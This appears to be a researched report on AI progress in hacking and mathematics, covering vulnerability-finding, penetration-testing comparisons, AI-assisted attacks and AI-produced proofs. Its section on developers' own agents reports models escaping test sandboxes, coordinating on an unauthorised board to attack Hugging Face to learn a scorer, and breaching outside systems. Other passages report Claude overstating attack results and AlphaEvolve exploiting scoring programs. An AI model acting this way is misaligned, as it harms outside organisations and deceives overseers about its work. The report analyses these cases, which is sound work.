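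The severity ratings look less reliable. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings, a little below the 62% that Anthropic's checkers confirmed. These figures suggest that about 40% of the flaws Claude counted as serious did not merit that rating, which still leaves thousands that did.

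False reports take up time that maintainers, many of them volunteers, cannot spare. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, received five reports from Mythos. Three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real security flaw. Even a 10% error rate creates a lot of work at Glasswing's scale. If rejecting a false report took two hours, rejecting 2,600 would take one person about two and a half working years. Anthropic pays outside firms to check most findings first, which spares the maintainers much of this work but also delays the reports. Some maintainers have still asked Anthropic to slow down.

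### Whether smaller models would have found the same flaws

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier says the widespread belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws is "just not true". He criticises Anthropic for withholding the details that would settle the question. The systems in the final of DARPA's contest found 18 real flaws using models from 2025, which supports part of his case. Anthropic acknowledges that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws.

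Anthropic replies that those models miss the most sophisticated flaws and are worse at exploiting what they find. Its best evidence comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because the searches covered different versions and may have differed in effort and harness. But such differences would have to be very large to explain a tenfold gap in a program that professionals have searched for decades.

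A small model that recognises a flaw when shown the faulty passage has done an easier job than a model that found the passage among millions of lines of code. A fair comparison would give both models the whole program and the same budget, and would count false reports as well as real flaws.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. If Schneier is right and attackers can find the same flaws with models that anyone can use, defenders gain little from the restriction.

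### AI agents and professionals on a university network

Penetration testers break into their clients' networks, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) reports the first comparison of its kind. AI agents and ten professionals tested the same computer science networks at a large university, which had about 8,000 machines in use by staff and students. Everyone began with an ordinary student account, and the researchers compared up to ten hours of work.

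Lin and colleagues tested six existing agents and one of their own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides up the work, creates sub-agents to pursue several leads at once, and passes their findings to a module that tries to filter out false ones. The researchers scored each finding for technical difficulty and for severity, with 8 points for a critical flaw and 1 for a trivial one. They ran two versions of ARTEMIS, one using only GPT-5 and the other using a mix of models, with Claude Sonnet 4 doing most of the detailed work.

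| Tester | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

The version that used a mix of models beat nine of the ten professionals, but its lead over the best of those nine was small. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for meaningful significance tests. Eight of the ten professionals made no false reports.

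The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional at roughly $60. People who cite the study often give that version's cost as $18 an hour, but $18 was the cost of the GPT-5 version, and almost half of its reports were wrong. At those hourly rates, ten hours of work produced valid findings for about $30 each with GPT-5, $66 with the mixed models that came second and $87 with the average professional, not counting the cost of checking false reports. AI was therefore cheaper in late 2025, but by a factor of about three at most.

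The harness made a large difference on real systems but little on Cybench's capture-the-flag puzzles. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent on the real systems, and 48.6% and 45.9% on the puzzles. Claude Code and another agent, MAPTA, refused to attack the real systems, but the same underlying models did so in ARTEMIS, so refusals depended partly on how the harness presented the task.

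ARTEMIS had trouble with tasks that required a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical weakness behind one that ARTEMIS missed. It also reported successful logins when the server had sent it back to the login page. But it got into an old server that none of the professionals did, because their browsers refused to open the page and ARTEMIS did not need a browser. When Lin and colleagues gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found all four, which suggests that it had trouble noticing flaws rather than exploiting them.

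The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would otherwise have blocked. The trial therefore measured how well the agents found weaknesses, not whether they could have stayed on the network. The professionals also had less time than the one or two weeks such a job usually takes. All the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the ranking almost certainly understates what agents could do a year later.

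### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. According to the security company ZeroFox's summary of press reports, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and the group succeeded four times before defenders stopped it.

Anthropic acknowledged in its report that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work. Outside researchers objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders confirm the attack. Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence, which gave it some reason to promote the story, but it seems unlikely to have invented a case of a customer misusing its product for espionage.

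The figure of 80 to 90% describes the share of the work, not the share of the skill. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and an attack can involve thousands of routine actions but only a few decisions that determine whether it succeeds. The four successes, about 13% of the targets, are more informative. That is a good success rate for attackers who can try many organisations, but it isn't evidence that they could break into a particular one.

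### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

Much of the AI-assisted hacking in late 2026 involved ARTEX, a penetration-testing harness that a Chinese developer published in July. The user connects it to an AI model and describes a goal in ordinary language, and its agents plan and carry out the steps. The developer withdrew the program in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. Attackers mostly connect it to DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models, which show no noticeable resistance when the user describes the job as penetration testing, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).

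The FBI reported that some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. These were the fastest cases, not the average (IBTimes Australia, *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks*, 2026). In South Korea, attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions that did not require a second proof of identity at login. The security company CrowdStrike thought the suspect was probably a 26-year-old in China who used ARTEX and Claude Code (Phillips, *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*, 2026). If so, one person did what might previously have taken a team, though the institutions lacked a basic protection.

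Other figures need similar care. The FBI's alert links ARTEX to a campaign that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers of a backup service. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026), that number counts attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches. CrowdStrike said that a Chinese group had breached about 140 targets in 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). That would be about 13 a day, which is plausible only if the group was breaking into any target it could.

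Three governments or government bodies then announced AI-assisted attacks within two weeks.

**The European Commission** detected a cyberattack on 22 October. It reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll and medical claims, for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). A spokesman confirmed "an AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool, but would not name the tool or the attackers. Politico reported that CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity service, had identified the tool as ARTEX. *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the Commission had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole. This is the best-supported of the three claims because investigators apparently recognised a specific tool. They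 have not published which steps the tool carried out or how the attackers got in.

**The UK's Department for Work and Pensions** took online welfare and pension services offline on 26 November after discovering an attack. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that it was "an AI-enabled attack", but his office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested this (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Speed is weak evidence, since ordinary scripts are fast too. Neither statement made clear whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. The department had found no evidence that customers' data was lost and kept making payments as normal.

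**The Canadian government** found on 25 November that someone had breached an online system for issuing export permits. The responsible minister said the wider activity on government networks appeared to involve AI-enabled tools, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). Canada said many of the techniques and weaknesses were well known and that AI helped attackers find and use them faster. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that Canada did not link the breach to the European or British attacks.

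News reports often list these cases with others from the same weeks, which can make AI-assisted hacking look more widespread than anyone has shown it to be. Italy and Switzerland also warned of autonomous AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure. A US Treasury bureau and the Czech government also had systems offline, but the reports mention no evidence of AI in either case.

The NCSC had already seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but the attackers were using known weaknesses, and the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks were instead faster, more persistent and cheaper, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The incident-response firm Arete drew a similar conclusion from a campaign against FortiGate firewalls, in which commercial AI tools let the attacker work at a scale that would normally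 need a larger group but did not replace technical skill.

### When developers' own agents broke in

Some of the most capable AI systems entered other organisations' computers without any criminal directing them. The July attack on Hugging Face began in an OpenAI security test in which the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

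The case is good evidence of the agents' hacking ability and shows that large numbers of agents can coordinate an attack. But these agents had hundreds of parallel attempts and a great deal of computing power, which few criminals could afford. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic disclosed later that month that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, so the models could reach the internet when they should have had access only to practice targets. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems.

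A CERT-EU threat briefing lists more cases. Meta reported that one of its models went online and broke into another organisation's computers. CERT-EU also counts 19 occasions when Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol acted on the live internet without authorisation. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, used a configuration mistake in its test environment to reach outside resources.

Several of these models got out of their test environments because of misconfiguration, so the cases are weak evidence that a model can escape from a well-built one. How much the later break-ins show about the models' hacking ability depends on how secure each outside organisation was, and developers have published little about that. Getting into an unprotected server demonstrates much less skill than getting past a company's defences. The cases do establish that models will sometimes attack systems that nobody told them to attack,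 which matters for the claim about AI systems acting without human control.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

AI can find flaws much faster than people can fix them. Applying the checkers' confirmation rate to all the findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical gives an estimated 3,900 or slightly fewer serious flaws in the open-source projects that Anthropic had scanned by May. Anthropic's higher count of fixes is 421 in almost five months, or about 85 a month. At that rate, fixing all the serious flaws would take nearly four years, even if every fix had dealt with one. Users must also install each fix before it protects them.

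The rate of fixes should improve, because Anthropic published its first figures early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, and has since said it will shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. Organisations that own their code can already move faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. The delay is therefore worst for widely used open-source software with few maintainers.

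An unfixed flaw does no harm until an attacker finds it too. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, so different searchers do find the same flaws. Thousands of unfixed flaws on a private list will therefore become more dangerous as attackers get better models.

Speed helps an intruder during an attack. CraftedSignal's *Autonomous Agentic AI-Driven Enterprise Intrusion* (2026) summarises a case reported by the security researchers at Unit 42, in which human attackers used AI agents to breach a company in under ten hours. Unit 42 estimated that the same work would take human testers about two weeks. The estimate comes from a security vendor and nobody ran the comparison, but the time saving is plausible for work that consists largely of repeated scanning and trial and error. The FBI notes that ARTEX creates a lot of noisy traffic,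 which may set off alarms. These alarms are of little use to a company whose staff read them the next morning, but may help a lot if the company can cut off a suspicious account automatically.

Low costs help both attackers and defenders. At $18 an hour, the cheaper version of ARTEMIS would cost about $38,000 for a year of 40-hour weeks, so a medium-sized company could test its network throughout the year instead of once, though it would still have to act on the results. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* argues that defenders who adopt AI systematically can make real progress, and that the outcome depends on who adopts it faster. That seems right for organisations with security staff. But an attacker needs only to download a program, and a small hospital or town council may have nobody to set up AI tools for its defence.

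None of this establishes that AI has made breaches more common or more severe overall. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* counted 174 groups acting against EU bodies and their partners in 2025, up from 110 in 2024. That 58% rise is in groups, not successful breaches, and it predates ARTEX. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported could partly come from attackers who would have struck anyway and have switched tools. A better measure would be the yearly number of successful intrusions, or the losses from them, compared with the earlier trend. The warnings from autumn 2026 rest on individual cases instead.

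For now, attackers probably have the advantage against organisations that are slow to install updates, while defenders probably have it where a capable company maintains its own software. Anthropic expects a risky period in which vulnerabilities are found faster than they are fixed, before software becomes much safer. The length of that period depends more on how quickly people install fixes than on how capable the next model is.

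### How the field evidence bears on the two versions of the claim

The weak version of the hacking claim, that AI makes it easy to compromise many poorly defended systems, is well supported. One person with a free tool and rented models could apparently steal customer data from several financial institutions. The Korean banks were missing login protection, and the Canadian systems had known weaknesses. These cases and the NCSC's general account all involve easy targets that attackers can now reach faster and in larger numbers.

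No confirmed real-world case supports the strong version, that AI can compromise any target the attacker picks. The breach of the European Commission comes closest, since the Commission is a prominent institution with its own cybersecurity service. But nobody has published how the attackers got in, and they may have tried many institutions and reached the Commission through a neglected system. The FBI observes that ARTEX is particularly good at finding such systems, including supplier portals and old services that get less attention than an organisation's main applications. A bank can have excellent central defences and still own dozens of these systems, so the line between easy and hard targets is less clear than the two versions suggest.

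Two findings make the strong version more plausible than it was in 2025. Mythos Preview found serious new flaws in Firefox and wolfSSL, whose developers take security seriously, and an attacker who knows of such a flaw does not have to wait for the victim to make a mistake. The Astra models took over AISI's hardened Zero Energy network, although nobody was defending it. An attack on a well-defended target would require finding new flaws, taking over a hardened network and staying hidden, and there is little evidence of progress in staying hidden.

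The lack of a confirmed case is only moderately reassuring, because the attackers of autumn 2026 mostly used cheap DeepSeek models that were well behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's best. Their results don't show the most an attacker could do with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards.

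## Mathematics and other research with checkable answers

The strong version of the science claim is most likely to hold in mathematics, because the work needs no laboratories or patients and a computer can check a finished proof. In July 2025, the best AI model could solve about one in twenty of the hardest problems in Epoch AI's main mathematics benchmark. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and specialists in computer-checked proofs certified it within a day.

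### How a computer checks a proof

Most of these results rely on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura built the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). The user writes a statement in Lean, such as "there are infinitely many prime numbers", and then a proof in small steps. Each step must follow from the axioms or from an earlier theorem, often one in Mathlib, a large shared library. A small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

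Developers can use the kernel to check proofs during reinforcement learning, which makes proofs as easy to train on as computer programs. They can also use it to filter a model's output. If a model proves a hard theorem in one attempt out of 1,000 and the attempts are independent, 5,000 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. The kernel will find any valid proof among these attempts, which would be too long and numerous for a team of mathematicians to read.

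A computer can check a proof once it has been translated into a formal language such as Lean, but the translation used to be slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has led an effort since 2024 to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, on a five-year grant. Dozens of Claude agents finished the translation in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Buzzard said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, since Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s. But translating proofs this quickly removes most of the delay in checking new ones.

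Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the file. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the real problem and judge whether the result matters. Lean can also have bugs. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed one that made Lean accept a short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that the bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1 and that a patch was available. Such bugs are a particular risk with AI-written proofs, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the checker. The usual protection is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people.

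### Exam problems and open problems

FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Each has a definite answer, such as a number, that a program can check. On Tier 4, the hardest part, the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and 48% in May 2026. In June, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch released a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version in September and later solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

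The correction probably accounts for part of the jump from 48% to 97.6%. If 42% of the old Tier 4 problems had wrong official answers, even a perfect model would have scored only about 58%. Some errors were surely less serious than that, but the models of May 2026 may have been closer to the highest possible score than they appeared.

People had already solved every FrontierMath problem, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model can find something new. Epoch built another benchmark to test that. It draws on the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester tracks on a website. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). He included only conjectures whose solution, if found by a human, would merit a paper in a high-level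 journal.

Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, without internet access, and must write a complete Lean proof or disproof within limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 in the same month that it nearly completed Tier 4. Epoch's total came to five when it counted extra attempts with larger budgets or different agents. A full run costs at most $20,400, so Astra's two solutions cost at most about $10,000 each, including the failed attempts.

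The $300 limit was reasonable. In August, OpenAI announced ten new results by an early version of Astra. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, or about $200 per result. But OpenAI had picked those ten from a larger number of attempts. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticized the company for not disclosing how many other problems it tried or what the failures cost. Epoch's test counts every failure, so its 3% is a much better estimate of how often Astra could solve an important open problem.

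That estimate was soon out of date as a measure of AI in general. By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release in early October.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a solution to a problem about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress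 in mathematics*.

According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each family answers one of those problems, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of them. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants OpenAI to name the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would let mathematicians see whether the successes came mainly from easier areas.

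About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That is roughly 156 results if each family has one main result. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some unformalised proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, but nobody could have read all the manuscripts in a day, so the final error rate will be higher.

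Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release marked a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. These opinions can all be right, because such a large collection can contain both important theorems and hundreds of results that few people wanted.

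### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved one of them by the beginning of September 2026. Since then, AI systems have been involved in four claims about the other six.

| Claim | Announced | What outsiders have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations, with an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Mathematicians believed the proof correct by late September |
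| Yang–Mills existence, half of the official problem (OpenAI) | 26 October | Five physicists accepted the Lean proof, but the written proof was still unpublished |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | 20 November | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof |
| Navier–Stokes equations, without an outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI) | 20 November | No outside check reported |

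The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's proof starts with a fluid at rest and applies a smooth force, producing a vortex that shrinks and spins ever faster. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran up to 10,000 agents for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars, and that another 17 hours of work produced a Lean proof. The company had tried all six open prize problems and solved one.

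Mathematicians quickly came to believe that the 166-page proof was technically correct, but they learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans", according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

People also disagree about how much the model's proof depended on human work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before it became public, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Nobody outside the company can settle the question, so the result is stronger evidence that the model can complete a very hard proof than that it found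 the approach without help.

**Yang–Mills.** Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem asks for proofs that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles (the "mass gap"). OpenAI claims to have proved only the first. Five outside physicists confirmed that its million lines of Lean code addressed the right question, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

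The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from a simple known set, has a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes below *x* stays within roughly √*x* of the standard estimate, ignoring a logarithmic factor. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claimed a weaker result, that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which would limit the error to roughly *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10^16, the first limit is about 10^8 and the second about 10^14. The full hypothesis superseded OpenAI's result within seven weeks.

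Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined. Several separate checkers had also accepted the proof, including two that come with formal proofs of their own reliability, which addresses the kind of bug that Trail of Bits found. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, not the more general version that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

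These checks are much stronger evidence than a company's announcement, and they leave little reason to doubt the result. By early December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules, written before such systems existed, require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The newer Navier–Stokes paper is less well supported. Its result is more striking because it drops the outside force, but the proof depends on a numerical certificate that had not yet been released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

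### Searching for better programs

Some research problems have solutions that a computer can score, even when nobody can prove which solution is best. Google DeepMind designed AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, for such problems. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores its results. A language model proposes changes, the scoring program tests each new version, and the next round builds on the best versions. After thousands of rounds, the program may differ greatly from the original.

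AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. DeepMind also tested it on more than 50 open mathematical problems, where it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. A program AlphaEvolve wrote for assigning jobs to computers recovered about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Later systems, including open-source ones, use the same approach as AlphaEvolve.

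The method works only where somebody can write a good scoring program. When Terence Tao and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in late 2025, it sometimes exploited weaknesses in the scoring program instead of solving the problem. A chemist can use the method to search for a better catalyst only if a simulation accurately predicts how the catalyst will behave.

### Science questions and research tasks

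Companies often cite two sets of exam questions as evidence of progress in science more broadly. One of them, GPQA Diamond, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that are hard to answer with a web search. Google reported a score of 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. That leaves only 16 wrong answers, too few to distinguish between the stronger models released since then, especially if some of the questions are faulty.

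Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from many fields, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% on it without tools. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology questions, so a rising score on those questions may partly reflect agreement with wrong answers. The exam does not test whether a model can plan an experiment, notice that an instrument is faulty or decide which result to pursue.

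First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, comes closer to research. Leading experts contributed ten problems from their own work that they had solved but not published, and the model had to write a full proof of each. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review, so scoring takes more effort than it does for Epoch's Erdős set. But the experts had already found good questions and knew that they had answers.

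### Whether AI solves only neglected or easy problems

A sceptic can accept all the verified proofs and still argue that AI mostly solves problems that few people had tried or that experts had nearly solved, and a good deal of evidence supports this. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Experts said that two of the most exciting of Astra's ten results in August used recent ideas without properly citing them, according to Scientific American. Mathematicians had also expected Navier–Stokes to be the next prize problem to be solved.

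The Yang–Mills proof built on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, found Balaban's programme very complex but saw no obvious obstacle in it. He believes "ten Balabans" would have reached the result by the 1990s.

Witten's remark also suggests the best reply to the sceptic. If an important problem stayed open for thirty years because too few people could do the work, a system that can do it is a real advance. Many fields have such problems, where experts know a promising route but nobody can spend a decade following it. The Erdős set is further evidence against the sceptic, because Bloom excluded problems that would interest nobody and a quarter of his list was solved in about two months.

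The Riemann hypothesis is even harder to dismiss. Many experts spent little time attacking it directly because they saw no workable approach, and generations of leading mathematicians had tried and failed. After this proof, it is no longer tenable to claim that AI can help only with easy or obscure problems.

The sceptic has a better case on the choice of questions. Alpöge had chosen the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood before Claude began to, in his words, "far outpace" him. People also chose the prize problems and the Erdős problems. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model itself posed some of the questions in the 722 manuscripts, because the questions seem too specific for anyone at the company to have thought of. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. Even if the model did pose them, inventing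 a specific question is easier than recognising an important one.

AI could speed up mathematics a great deal even if people still chose the questions. A few hundred experts could supply more good questions than the whole profession can now answer. Good answers can also lead to new questions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that the company's disproof of an Erdős conjecture in May has already inspired further work.

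A more serious limit is how fast people can understand the results. Alpöge admits that his own summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense". An engineer or cryptographer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can use it as soon as Lean verifies it, but mathematicians mostly want to know why it is true, partly because the reasons help them with the next problem. Counting certified theorems will therefore overstate progress until people, or AI systems that write more clearly, turn the proofs into explanations.

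Competition from AI may also slow the exchange of ideas. Tao warned after the Navier–Stokes announcement that even a rumour of someone's project can now trigger a huge AI effort to finish it first (quoted in Willison 2026). Mathematicians who fear this have a reason to keep promising ideas private, and AI systems have so far depended heavily on ideas people published.

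## Whether AI is speeding up whole fields of science

A computer can check a finished proof in hours, but a biologist may need months of experiments to test an idea, and a doctor may need years of trials. Much of the time in biology and medicine goes into work that a language model can't do by itself. How much AI can speed up a field depends on how much time such work takes and whether it can be shortened.

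### The bottleneck argument

The formula relating faster coding to software releases, 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*), also applies to research, with *f* as the share of the work that AI makes *s* times faster. If AI makes half the work in a field ten times faster, the whole field speeds up by 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same amount, the field speeds up by 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3 times. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, the field would speed up by at most 2 times in the first case and 10 times in the second.

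In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist Tim Requarth makes the same argument without algebra. Borrowing a comparison from another analysis, he writes that treating AI as a general accelerant for science is like adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay.

Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years implies roughly a tenfold speed-up. By the formula, AI would have to do at least 90% of the work almost instantly, or the slow steps would have to become shorter too. Amodei expects the slow steps to shorten. In "Machines of Loving Grace", he argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a few tools and techniques, such as gene editing, and that a small number of researchers invent most of them, so having many more researchers of that quality, including AI ones, could produce better experimental methods. He also argues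 that clinical trials are slow partly because so many drugs barely work.

The argument about trials has a sound statistical basis. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. If the slow half of the work in the first example became three times faster, the overall speed-up would rise from 1.8 to 4.6. But some waiting is hard to remove. A trial testing whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years takes ten years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome. Amodei accepts a limit of this kind. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one.

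The formula doesn't account for failure, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of drugs entering trials would yield twice as many medicines, even if trials took just as long.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Experiments also depend on manual skill, which is difficult to learn from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help beginners acquire it. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to complete tasks that included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

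Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it. With so few completions, the result is compatible with AI helping a good deal or not at all. Hong and colleagues had expected far higher completion rates, and calculated that at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

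The results for individual tasks are more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran that analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

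AI helped least with assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, errors that a beginner can't easily spot. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show how to hold a pipette and what healthy cells look like. During the trial, people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped.

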